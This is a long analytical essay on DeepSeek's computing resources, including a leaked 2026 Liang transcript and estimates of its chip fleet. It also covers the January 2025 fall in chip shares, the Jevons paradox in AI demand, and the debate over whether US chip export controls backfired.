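In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, to develop a new model. Nvidia called the smuggling method described in the report far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it. Even if the report is true, DeepSeek acquired those chips after V3, so the report doesn't support the figure of 50,000 Hoppers.

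### The figure attributed to Liang

In July 2026 a document began to circulate in China that appeared to be a transcript of a meeting on 20 May between Liang and investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. In it, Liang says DeepSeek has about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest by a Chinese news site, gives the same figure.

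In the full text, Liang also said that the company's total computing had been fairly small the year before. He said it was now expanding very aggressively and that many machines might still be on their way. He expected large deliveries over the following months, almost all from Nvidia.

Liang also said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", when explaining why large internet companies needed chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, more than DeepSeek did. He did not say which chips he meant or which rules they broke. The most natural reading is that he meant Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China. But in 2026 Beijing was also holding up imports of Nvidia chips, even ones that Washington had licensed, so the chips may have broken Chinese rules instead, or both countries' rules. The remark is consistent with the smuggling allegations but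 does not confirm them, and it concerns what DeepSeek could buy in 2026, not what it had when it trained V3.

DeepSeek was also due to receive 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Liang estimated that four of them did the work of one Nvidia GB300, which would make the order equivalent to about 4,000 GB300s. The order is probably not part of the 20,000, because he did not expect Huawei's new servers until the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

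### How far to trust the transcript

The document is a 42-page PDF, and 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, quotes the note on its origin. The note names an audio file about 3 hours and 44 minutes long. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recording and an AI system edited the text, work that the note dates to 16 July. The note warns that some names and numbers may be wrong and refers readers to the original recording as the authority. 姚 searched for that recording but found no public copy, and no public confirmation by Liang or DeepSeek.

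李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed that the meeting took place in May and called the content authentic and credible. 李 and 温 did not name the institutions, which may have confirmed the document in general without checking each number in it.

Bloomberg was more cautious. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and that DeepSeek had not immediately responded to questions. They also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. If so, the meeting was real and Liang thought something had leaked from it. A DeepSeek insider told Sina Tech that such reports about the funding were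 not credible and that most outside information was false or guesswork, which falls short of denying the transcript. Feng (2026) also reported that the company had not officially confirmed the transcript.

Beliūnas argues that the details keep proving accurate, and his main example is pricing. Liang said that DeepSeek set its prices so that a server paid for itself in ten months. A server that lasts five years would then earn back its price six times, which is close to the 545 per cent margin that DeepSeek had published. This is reasonable evidence that the speaker knew the business. It is weaker evidence against a forgery, because the margin had been public for more than a year, and it is no evidence about the number of chips. Beliūnas also calls the chip counts the first "on-the-record" ones from a leading Chinese laboratory, which is too generous for a leaked document that the company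 has not confirmed.

The warning about numbers is reasonable. One passage gives the possible size of a future model as 150 billion, 156 billion or "255" active parameters, while an investor later repeats the range as 150 to 250 billion. The software seems to have transcribed the letter B, for billion, as a digit. The figure of 20,000 chips is less likely to be this kind of mistake because Liang gives it twice within a few sentences. Still, the software could have made the same error twice, or the AI editing could have made two different numbers agree.

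On balance the transcript is probably a fair record of what Liang told his investors. Whether he told them everything is another matter.

### Comparing the two figures

An H20 performs up to about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100, or about 15 per cent as many. If 30,000 of the 50,000 Hoppers were H20s, Patel and colleagues' estimate converts as follows:

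10,000 H800s + 10,000 H100s + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100-equivalents

The next table puts this beside the other figures. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s add about 3,200 H100-equivalents where they are included.

| Fleet | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| V3 training cluster | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| V3 cluster and High-Flyer's A100s | 12,048 | 5,200 |
| Patel and colleagues, Hopper chips | 50,000 | 24,500 |
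| Patel and colleagues, with the A100s | 60,000 | 27,700 |
| Wang's version | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Liang, May 2026 | Not given | 20,000 |
| Liang, before the latest deliveries | Not given | Under 10,000 |

The 2025 estimate of 24,500 and Liang's figure of 20,000 are fairly close, but they are 16 months apart. If most of Liang's 20,000 arrived in spring 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 of them before then, at most about two-fifths of the 2025 estimate. If three-quarters were new, it had 5,000, close to what the V3 cluster and the old A100s would provide by themselves.

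Liang did not define "H-equivalent", so he may have used a different conversion from the one here. But counting H20s by their usefulness for serving users would widen the gap, because they are better at that than their arithmetic speed suggests, and 30,000 of them would then come to far more than 4,500 H100-equivalents.

The H20s make surprisingly little difference to the comparison. Without them, the 2025 estimate is still 20,000 chips, made up of 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It falls to Liang's level only if the H100s are removed too, so an explanation of the gap has to account for the H100s above all.

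Sharing with High-Flyer could explain some of the gap. Patel and colleagues counted chips that both companies used, while Liang may have counted only DeepSeek's. He also told the investors that DeepSeek did not have many cards when he founded it, although High-Flyer already owned 10,000 A100s. That suggests he counts the two companies' chips separately, or that he likes to present DeepSeek as having started small. But for sharing to explain the whole gap, High-Flyer would have had to keep at least 14,500 H100-equivalents for itself. That is more than four times the computing power of its A100 machine, which seems like a lot for a trading business.

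Renting is a natural explanation for the H100s in particular. A contract for H100s in Malaysia, for example, could have given DeepSeek access in January 2025 and expired before May 2026, leaving none to count. But Liang said in the transcript that DeepSeek had built all its clusters itself, and Patel and colleagues also thought it mostly ran its own data centres. Some renting is quite possible, but 10,000 rented chips would have been more than a minor exception.

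Chip retirement explains almost nothing. Liang said Nvidia chips could be written off over five years, which would put High-Flyer's A100s from 2021 at the end of their lives, but those chips are not among the 50,000 Hoppers. The H800s, and any H100s bought at about the same time, would have been no more than about three years old.

The transcription software may have got the 20,000 figure wrong, but that error alone would not affect Liang's remarks that most of the chips were new and that the company had little computing power the year before. Both remarks point to a small fleet in 2025, whatever the total was in 2026.

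Liang may also have given a low figure on purpose. He was asking investors for money to buy chips, and a small fleet would make DeepSeek's need look greater and its past results more impressive. He also had reason to leave out any chips that he could not account for legally. But the investors were about to put in some $7 billion and could have asked to see the hardware. Liang also had less reason to mislead them than he would have had in public, since the moderator asked them not to pass on sensitive details such as the number of cards.

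That leaves the possibility that SemiAnalysis overestimated. It could have counted H20s that DeepSeek had ordered but not received, and the licence requirement of April 2025 may have stopped some of those deliveries. DeepSeek reported that it served all its users on H800s in February 2025, which also suggests an overestimate. A company with 30,000 H20s in its data centres would surely have used some of them to serve users, since that is what they do best. No comparable evidence exists for the H100s. There is only SemiAnalysis's estimate, whose basis it has not published, and an official's remark about "large volumes".

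The most likely explanation seems to be that the estimate was too high and that some of the chips belonged to High-Flyer or a cloud provider. DeepSeek itself would then have had perhaps 4,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, although 24,500 remains possible if Liang understated the number or the transcript is unreliable. V3's final training run would have used 3 to 8 per cent of the smaller fleet's annual computing capacity, or a little over 1 per cent of the larger fleet's.

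## The fall in chip shares in January 2025

DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month before chip shares fell. Nvidia's shares rose about 6 per cent between the start of the year and Friday 24 January 2025, so if investors had read the V3 report, it had not led them to sell. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) describes the weeks before the fall as relatively quiet on Bluesky.

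DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, when the US stock market was closed for a holiday. US Google searches for "DeepSeek" jumped that day and kept climbing until 28 January (Zhao 2025, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*). AI shares at first rallied on Wednesday 22 January, after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). That week Nvidia overtook Apple as the most valuable listed company.

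On Saturday 25 January the investor Jeffrey Emanuel wrote in a blog post, which Utility Dive quotes, that DeepSeek's models might have cost 45 times less to train than leading American ones. On Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment", and DeepSeek's chatbot passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Selling began in Asia on Monday and spread to Europe and then New York.

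### The losses

Nvidia closed just under 17 per cent lower and lost $593 billion in market value, according to Carew and colleagues. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives a slightly smaller loss. The two reports seem to have used different closing prices, $118.42 and $118.58, which on about 24.5 billion shares accounts for the $4 billion difference. Either loss is more than double the previous one-day record for any company, the $279 billion that Nvidia lost in September 2024.

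Other suppliers of data centres fell as far or further, while some of the biggest buyers of chips gained.

| Company | Business | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-centre power and cooling | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Arista Networks | Network equipment | −22.4% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity, mostly nuclear | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
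| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing and software | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Google's parent | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Social networks | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.2% |

The Nasdaq index lost 3.1 per cent. In Europe, ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, fell 7 per cent, and in Japan, the technology investor SoftBank fell 8.3 per cent. Reuters, in a report carried by Nukta, puts the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI at more than $1 trillion.

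Nvidia rose 8.9 per cent on Tuesday, recovering about 44 per cent of Monday's loss and leaving the shares roughly 10 per cent below Friday's close. Power companies recovered less. Yahoo Finance's *AI power stocks attempt rebound as DeepSeek release casts 'uncertainty' over industry* reported Vistra up a little over 4 per cent during the day and Constellation flat. Losses continued in Japan, where SoftBank was down another 6.7 per cent at one point, according to Fortune. In March, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, counted the fall among a few "jitters" that had not ended the generally positive mood (*Markets caught in cross-currents*, 2025). It also noted that strong earnings at technology companies were supporting American share prices.

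### What moved the shares

Investors had several reasons to sell on that Monday: the $6 million figure, R1's abilities, its low price to users, the popularity of the app, and share prices that already reflected expectations of years of growth. Researchers have studied the episode, but nobody has separated the effects of all five.

Zhao's preliminary working paper is an event study. It measures each share's "abnormal" return, which is the difference between its actual return and the return a statistical model predicts from the movement of the whole market, the company's size and how highly investors value its assets. From 21 to 28 January, providers of generative AI and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 per cent. Among companies that might use AI, those that had mentioned generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 gained 1.2 per cent relative to those that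 had not, or about $200 billion across 733 companies. Zhao found no such effect when sorting companies by talk of tariffs instead, or in the six trading days before the release.

The gains were larger at companies that were short of money or had sensitive data to protect. This pattern fits a model that companies can download free and run on their own machines. It is little evidence about the training cost, which does not directly affect a company that only wants to use the model. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a conference paper, also found a significant negative reaction in US chip shares, but that reaction alone does not show what caused it.

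The July 2026 release of Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allows a rough comparison. Kimi K3 was also close to the best American models but was not especially cheap. Taboga (2026) compares the two market falls in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

| | January 2025, after R1 | July 2026, after Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
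| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese rival | Not listed | −17.1% |

Nvidia's shares fell much less after the release of a strong Chinese model with no claim of low cost, so the low cost probably mattered in January 2025. But Taboga does not adjust the returns for other news and warns against reading them as effects of the releases. Both falls came during an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider repricing of chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Investors in 2026 had also seen demand for chips hold up after R1. "Low cost" is also ambiguous, because R1 was cheap to use as well as to train. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

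The $6 million figure had been public since December, and R1's abilities had been public for four trading days before the fall. Neither had been enough on its own to cause it. Emanuel's post and the app's rise to first place both came while US markets were closed for the weekend, so daily share prices can't show which mattered more. Investors probably looked at DeepSeek because of the app and then found the cost figure, which many news reports gave as the cost of building the whole model.

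High valuations made a large fall easier. Carew and colleagues report that Nvidia's shares had risen 239 per cent in 2023 and 171 per cent in 2024, and traded at 56 times earnings. At such a price, even a small cut in expected growth sharply reduces a share's value. Benzinga's *7 AI Infrastructure Stocks Plunge Over 20%* (2025) lists seven other companies whose shares fell more than 20 per cent, and all seven had gained at least 87 per cent in 2024. But the earlier gains don't explain which shares fell most, since Arista had gained half as much as Nvidia in 2024 and fell by a larger percentage on the day.

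### The investors' inference

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's success could mean less demand for chips, less need for new power plants and less need for large data centres. Written out as steps, the argument goes:

1. DeepSeek trained a frontier model for $6 million.
2. Other laboratories can do the same, so they will need far fewer chips.
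3. Planned spending on chips, data centres and power is therefore excessive.

The premise is wrong as stated, because $6 million covers only the final training run. With experiments and a year of wages, V3 probably cost $28 million to $55 million. But an investor could make the same argument without a dollar figure, because V3's final run took one-eleventh as much computing as Llama's.

The argument fails because cheaper training does not imply that laboratories need fewer chips. Final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's computing. Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, and serving users required more computing still. If final runs had needed no computing and nothing else had changed, OpenAI's research and development computing would have fallen by about a tenth.

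Cheaper methods also make experiments cheaper, so the possible saving is larger than that. But the inference also depends on laboratories being content with last year's model once they can build it for less. They had been able to do so for years, because the computing needed for a given ability was already falling severalfold a year. Patel and colleagues point out that laboratories had responded by spending more in total to get better models. They cite Amodei's explanation that developers put any saving into a bigger model because a more capable one is worth so much. If efficiency gains reduced chip purchases, the purchases should have been shrinking well before DeepSeek.

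A weaker defence of Nvidia came from Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares. A portfolio manager there told Reuters that DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs, not data centres. This is wrong, because the phone app only sends questions to a model running in a data centre. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *AI stock rout* made a better argument, saying they thought demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If so, a modest fall in demand would shorten the queue for chips before it reduced Nvidia's sales.

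Planned spending could still be excessive even if laboratories use every chip they buy, because they might lose money if competitors give similar models away. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) argues that the valuations of big technology companies assumed something close to monopoly profits, which DeepSeek put in doubt. This is a reasonable worry about companies that sell AI models, but it is a less convincing explanation for 27 January, when shares in Microsoft and Alphabet fell far less than those of companies selling chips, cooling equipment and electricity.

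### The Jevons paradox

On the day of the fall, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Fortune reported that Bank of America analysts made the same argument the next day. Nadella had an interest in this argument because Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres.

The economist William Stanley Jevons described the effect in *The Coal Question* (1865). James Watt's steam engine and later improvements got more work out of each ton of coal. This made steam power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that Britain burned more coal overall.

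This outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1 means that a small fall in price, say 1 per cent, raises use by the same percentage. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each task by a factor g, prices fall by the same factor, and the elasticity is a constant ε. Then:

use grows by a factor of g^ε

total computing grows by a factor of g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

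Total computing therefore rises only if the elasticity is above 1. The next table works this out for a tenfold gain in efficiency.

| Elasticity | Use of AI | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls by 68% |
| 0.94 | 8.7 times as much | Falls by 13% |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as much | Rises by 26% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | Rises tenfold |

Published elasticity estimates are close to the dividing line of 1 or below it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Their preliminary estimate of the short-run elasticity was just above 1, which they interpreted as leaving "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". For ordinary rented cloud machines, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites one study with average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 and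 another with an elasticity of about 0.5.

Short-run estimates probably understate the effect because they leave out uses that take years to develop, just as Jevons's steam engines took time to spread. Customers can also respond to lower prices by buying better AI. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's (2025) summary of a talk by Fradkin, the average price users paid stayed roughly flat while the price of a given level of ability fell. A related article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that the median ability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Those customers spent their savings on more capable models, much as the laboratories do in training.

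### Chip demand after the fall

GPU rental prices give mixed evidence for 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote on 31 January that the Jevons paradox was "overhyped" but closer to reality than the idea of a chip glut, and that demand for DeepSeek's models was already affecting H100 and H200 prices. Any increase did not last. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index of H100 rents that fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, and SemiAnalysis dates the low in one-year contract prices to October 2025.

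Falling rental prices do not show that demand fell, because Nvidia was delivering a newer and more efficient generation of chips at the same time. But they also do not support the claim that DeepSeek set off a rush for computing. That rush came a year later. By March 2026 the one-year H100 rental price had risen almost 40 per cent from its low, and SemiAnalysis found nearly all capacity sold out. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, reports that the median posted price for chips of the H100 and A100 generations rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, even though the chips were two years older.

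The large technology companies did not cut their spending. Introl's *AWS Raises GPU Prices 15%* gives a projection of more than $600 billion in capital spending by the biggest cloud companies in 2026, up 36 per cent, which implies about $440 billion in 2025. Investors still worried about overspending, but for a different reason than in January 2025. The Bank for International Settlements reported that their fears grew in early 2026 because technology companies were planning to spend more.

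Nvidia's revenue is the clearest test of the prediction that laboratories would buy fewer chips. It was $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, according to Taboga. In November 2026 the company reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That was 2.6 times its revenue in the April 2025 quarter, a year and a half earlier.

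Taboga calls this growth "Jevons paradox in practice", meaning that demand rose because AI became more efficient. Rising sales alone can't establish that, because demand could have risen for other reasons. Companies had announced Stargate before investors noticed DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage of early 2026 mainly to coding agents and to image and video generation, along with new funding for AI companies. Higher memory prices also delayed new servers, which raised rents without any increase in demand.

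The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about 11- to 32-fold over the year and a half in which Nvidia's revenue grew 2.6-fold. If all of that fall came from using less computing per task, total computing would have risen by only 27 to 41 per cent with an elasticity of 1.1, and would have fallen with an elasticity of 0.9. This rough calculation suggests that, on the short-run estimates, most of Nvidia's revenue growth came from something other than lower prices, most likely from models becoming able to do more.

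The two causes are hard to separate over a longer period. Taboga estimates that total weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, though part of that increase came from the marketplace's own growth. Agents account for some of the increase because they use far more tokens per task than a chatbot does. They became useful because models improved, but few customers would have run them at 2024 prices. Greater efficiency therefore probably raised demand for chips. It is unknown how much of that demand would have come without it, and DeepSeek was responsible for only part of the efficiency gains, since other developers were also cutting costs.

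## What was predicted about Chinese computing from the figure

In the weeks around the fall in share prices, policy analysts used DeepSeek's figure to predict whether the United States could hold back Chinese AI by restricting chip exports. Some concluded that the controls had backfired. Others replied that the controls had not yet taken effect, or that more efficient methods would help whoever had the most chips, and many defenders of the controls made both arguments.

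### The argument that the controls backfired

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the share fall, argues that "scarcity fosters innovation". The reasoning has four steps:

1. US rules leave Chinese laboratories with much less computing than American ones.
2. Engineers who can't add chips look for ways to need fewer, while engineers with plenty of chips have less reason to.
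3. Chinese laboratories therefore find more efficient methods, such as those behind V3.
4. China will eventually make leading chips of its own, and will then have both the chips and the methods.

The prediction is that Chinese laboratories will keep pace with little computing power, and will become stronger still once Chinese chips improve. Brookings made this argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims proving accurate. The law professor Angela Zhang (2025) agreed that US export controls had backfired, writing that they had spurred the kinds of innovation that would let Chinese companies challenge American ones.

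Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, also thought the constraints had forced DeepSeek to be efficient. But his main conclusion, in Hotham (2025), *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*, was only that controls are "ineffective at preventing other countries from developing frontier models". V3 is good evidence for that. Showing that the controls backfired would also require evidence that China was further ahead than it would have been without them.

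*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes that export controls caused Chinese laboratories to pursue efficiency. It points out that American laboratories were already pursuing it too, so the controls can't have been the cause. It also argues that with more chips, China might already have overtaken the United States. Because Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, those it did not sell to China mostly went to American companies.

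V3's design only weakly supports the argument that export controls backfired by pushing Chinese labs to become more efficient. DeepSeek did have to work around the H800's slow links between chips, but most of the saving came from mixture of experts, which also saves computing on unrestricted chips. High-Flyer was also frugal with hardware before the controls began.

Amodei went further and denied that DeepSeek was especially short of chips. He took the reported 50,000 Hopper chips and guessed that the big American companies had two to three times as many, or 100,000 to 150,000. If DeepSeek had the equivalent of 4,000 to 10,000 H100s, which seems more likely, the American companies had 10 to almost 40 times as many. In that case DeepSeek was short of chips, though the shortage might not have been what made it efficient.

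The last step of the Brookings argument is the weakest. Brookings says China will "inevitably" learn to make leading chips, but gives no date. CSIS expected Chinese manufacturers to stay several generations behind for many years, because they cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing chips.

The argument continued after January 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) still cites DeepSeek as a laboratory that adapted to hardware limits instead of being held back by them, though it accepts that the controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies.

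### What Liang said about chips

In July 2024, five months before V3, an interviewer asked Liang whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. He answered that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Defenders of the controls have often quoted the remark, and it is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted more chips than it could get. It doesn't refute the backfire argument, because a company can suffer from a shortage and still learn to use chips more efficiently.

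Another passage in the interview fits that argument less well, because it shows that Liang still thought Chinese methods were less efficient than the best foreign ones almost two years after the first chip rule. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing as the best foreign ones, twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. He attributed the gap to methods and data, so it would have existed even with identical chips, though CSIS treats it as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s.

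### The argument that the controls had not yet taken effect

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND who studies computing and AI policy, made this argument with Sihao Huang in late January 2025. Heim and Huang wrote that the controls "haven't yet had time to bite". Their reasoning was:

1. The rules did not really restrict training chips until October 2023, when they first covered the H800.
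2. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which do nearly as well as H100s for its purposes.
3. Chinese laboratories can keep using the data centres they built before the rules changed.
4. The shortage will appear when they have to expand or replace those data centres, especially if new models need 100,000 chips.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, Dylan Patel said that DeepSeek had bought the V3 cluster in late 2023 and needed the following year for research. In their report, Patel and colleagues called the lag in the controls "the key" to DeepSeek's large fleet. By this argument, later Chinese models will fall further behind as American companies move to newer chips. Amodei likewise expected the gap in computing to "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters.

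CSIS explains why the 2022 rule did not stop sales of the H800. US officials had expected the rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought that Nvidia would need years to design a replacement. They did not know that Nvidia could slow down finished chips using the tiny electrical fuses it builds in to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia used these fuses to turn A100s into A800s, and the H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until October 2023.

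Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in roughly that period came to more than $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips. At $30,000 each, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have made up less than 1 per cent of the $9 billion. Chinese companies therefore probably bought enough good chips to train many models of V3's size, and the effect of the ban could have taken years to show.

In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Heim and his colleague Ashley Lin also considered what would have happened if the first rule had worked. They wrote that DeepSeek would have needed H20s, whose arithmetic is 6.7 times slower than the H100's. At that ratio, pre-training V3 on 2,048 chips would have taken about a year instead of 54 days, and finishing in 54 days would have required about 13,700 chips. The actual slowdown would have been smaller, because V3's H800s reached only 35 per cent of their peak speed and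 the H20 has faster links. An effective rule in 2022 would probably have delayed V3 and made it more expensive, but not prevented it.

The prediction has no deadline, so if a later Chinese model does well, a defender can always point to another gap in the controls. There were many such gaps. In spring 2025, Heim described in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. He estimated that they provided as much computing power as a million H100s. Chinese companies had also stockpiled memory for AI chips while Washington was still preparing restrictions on it.

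These failures make the argument hard to test by looking only at how well Chinese models perform. If Chinese laboratories keep up after gaining access to many more chips, the controls have leaked, and the result doesn't show what effective controls would do. The argument would be seriously weakened only if Chinese computing fell far behind and the models still kept up.

### The argument that efficiency and scale multiply

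Konstantin Pilz and Heim argued that DeepSeek's methods made computing more important. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, their article from the same period, explains that a more efficient method has two uses. A developer can build an existing model with fewer chips, or a better model with the same chips. Heim and Huang call these the "access effect" and the "performance effect". In its simplest form:

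effective computing = efficiency of the methods × computing

Suppose an American laboratory has ten times as much computing as a Chinese one, and the Chinese laboratory finds a method that triples efficiency. The American advantage in effective computing then shrinks from 10 times to about 3.3 times. If the American laboratory copies the method, the ratio returns to 10, though both laboratories can now train better models. CSIS adds that American companies can use DeepSeek's published methods, while DeepSeek cannot copy their chips.

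Amodei based his forecast on this argument. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. He left open whether China would:

- If China got millions of chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might gain a military lead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses.
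- If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. They might turn that into a lasting lead by using AI to build better AI.

Amodei thought that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips would be hard to move physically. V3 is weak evidence about this forecast, since a million chips is almost 500 times the V3 cluster. The TSMC case is more relevant because Huawei obtained silicon on roughly the million-chip scale without smuggling finished Nvidia chips, by a route that Amodei does not discuss in his essay.

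Patel agreed that computing would matter if AI transformed the economy within five to ten years. Otherwise, he told Fridman, the controls were "absolutely guaranteeing that China will win long-term". The case for the controls therefore depends partly on how soon AI transforms the economy, which DeepSeek's training cost does not help predict.

### How far behind less computing leaves a follower

When both sides share a new method, the leader's proportional advantage stays the same. Its future size depends on how fast each side's computing grows.

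CSIS repeats Epoch AI's estimates that methods improve threefold a year and that the computing behind leading models grows 4.6-fold a year. Together they raise effective computing by a factor of 13.8. A follower with the same methods but less computing reaches the leader's present level after:

lag in years = ln(leader's computing ÷ follower's computing) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the follower's effective computing)

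The next table applies this to a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's computing. The leader's computing grows 4.6-fold a year in every row.

| Yearly growth in the follower's computing | Lag at the start | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Twofold | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| None | 2.1 years | 3.5 years |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power is less than a year behind, as long as its computing grows as fast as the leader's. Controls that slow its growth make the lag longer every year. The calculation assumes that new methods spread immediately and that both sides put the same share of their computing into their best model. A follower can shorten the lag by concentrating its chips on one training run, but the lag grows if it is slow to learn new methods.

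The scenario in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028, because "it all comes down to compute". At the growth rates above, that lag corresponds to only a two- to fourfold difference in effective compute. In the scenario, China also steals American methods and models, which would reduce the lag without more chips.

The leader could gain disproportionately if some methods work better in larger runs. Sanderson and colleagues call such methods "compute-dependent" and include mixture of experts among them, with the largest benefits above about 10^23 FLOP. V3 used more than 30 times that much, so DeepSeek was already training at a large enough scale to benefit. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, these methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. Methods that should help at any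 scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The models were far too small to show what happens at the frontier, but the results suggest that limits on chips would slow progress without stopping it.

### Where a shortage would show

A shortage of chips may limit the number of users a country can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies use 60 to 80 per cent of their computing to serve users. On the same podcast as Patel, Nathan Lambert said that 2,000 GPUs are not hard to get, but that effective controls could keep a Chinese company from using 100,000 just to run a service like ChatGPT. Yasir Atalan, who is more critical of the controls, also expected serving users to be China's bottleneck. He wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that controls "cannot kill innovation" but would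 limit how far Chinese AI could scale.

Heim made the same distinction that spring, when he forecast that China would match American models during 2025 while the United States kept about ten times as much computing. The article's chart gives the United States 77 per cent and China 12 per cent, which is closer to six times. He compared chips to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many products or sell them as widely.

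Heim and the people who thought the controls had backfired therefore predicted nearly the same quality for Chinese models in 2025. They disagreed about how much that quality mattered.

### Why one run cannot measure a fleet or a country

The V3 run is little evidence of whether DeepSeek had 5,000 Hopper chips or 50,000, because it is about equally likely in either case. A company with many chips may still choose a small run, either to get a cheap model or to save chips for experiments.

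According to Patel, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s after buying more than 400,000 GPUs. Anyone who took the training cluster for Meta's whole fleet would have underestimated the fleet by a factor of about 25. Applying the same ratio to DeepSeek's 2,048 chips gives a fleet of about 51,000, which is very close to SemiAnalysis's estimate only by coincidence, because Meta used most of its chips for things like recommending videos, and DeepSeek had no such business.

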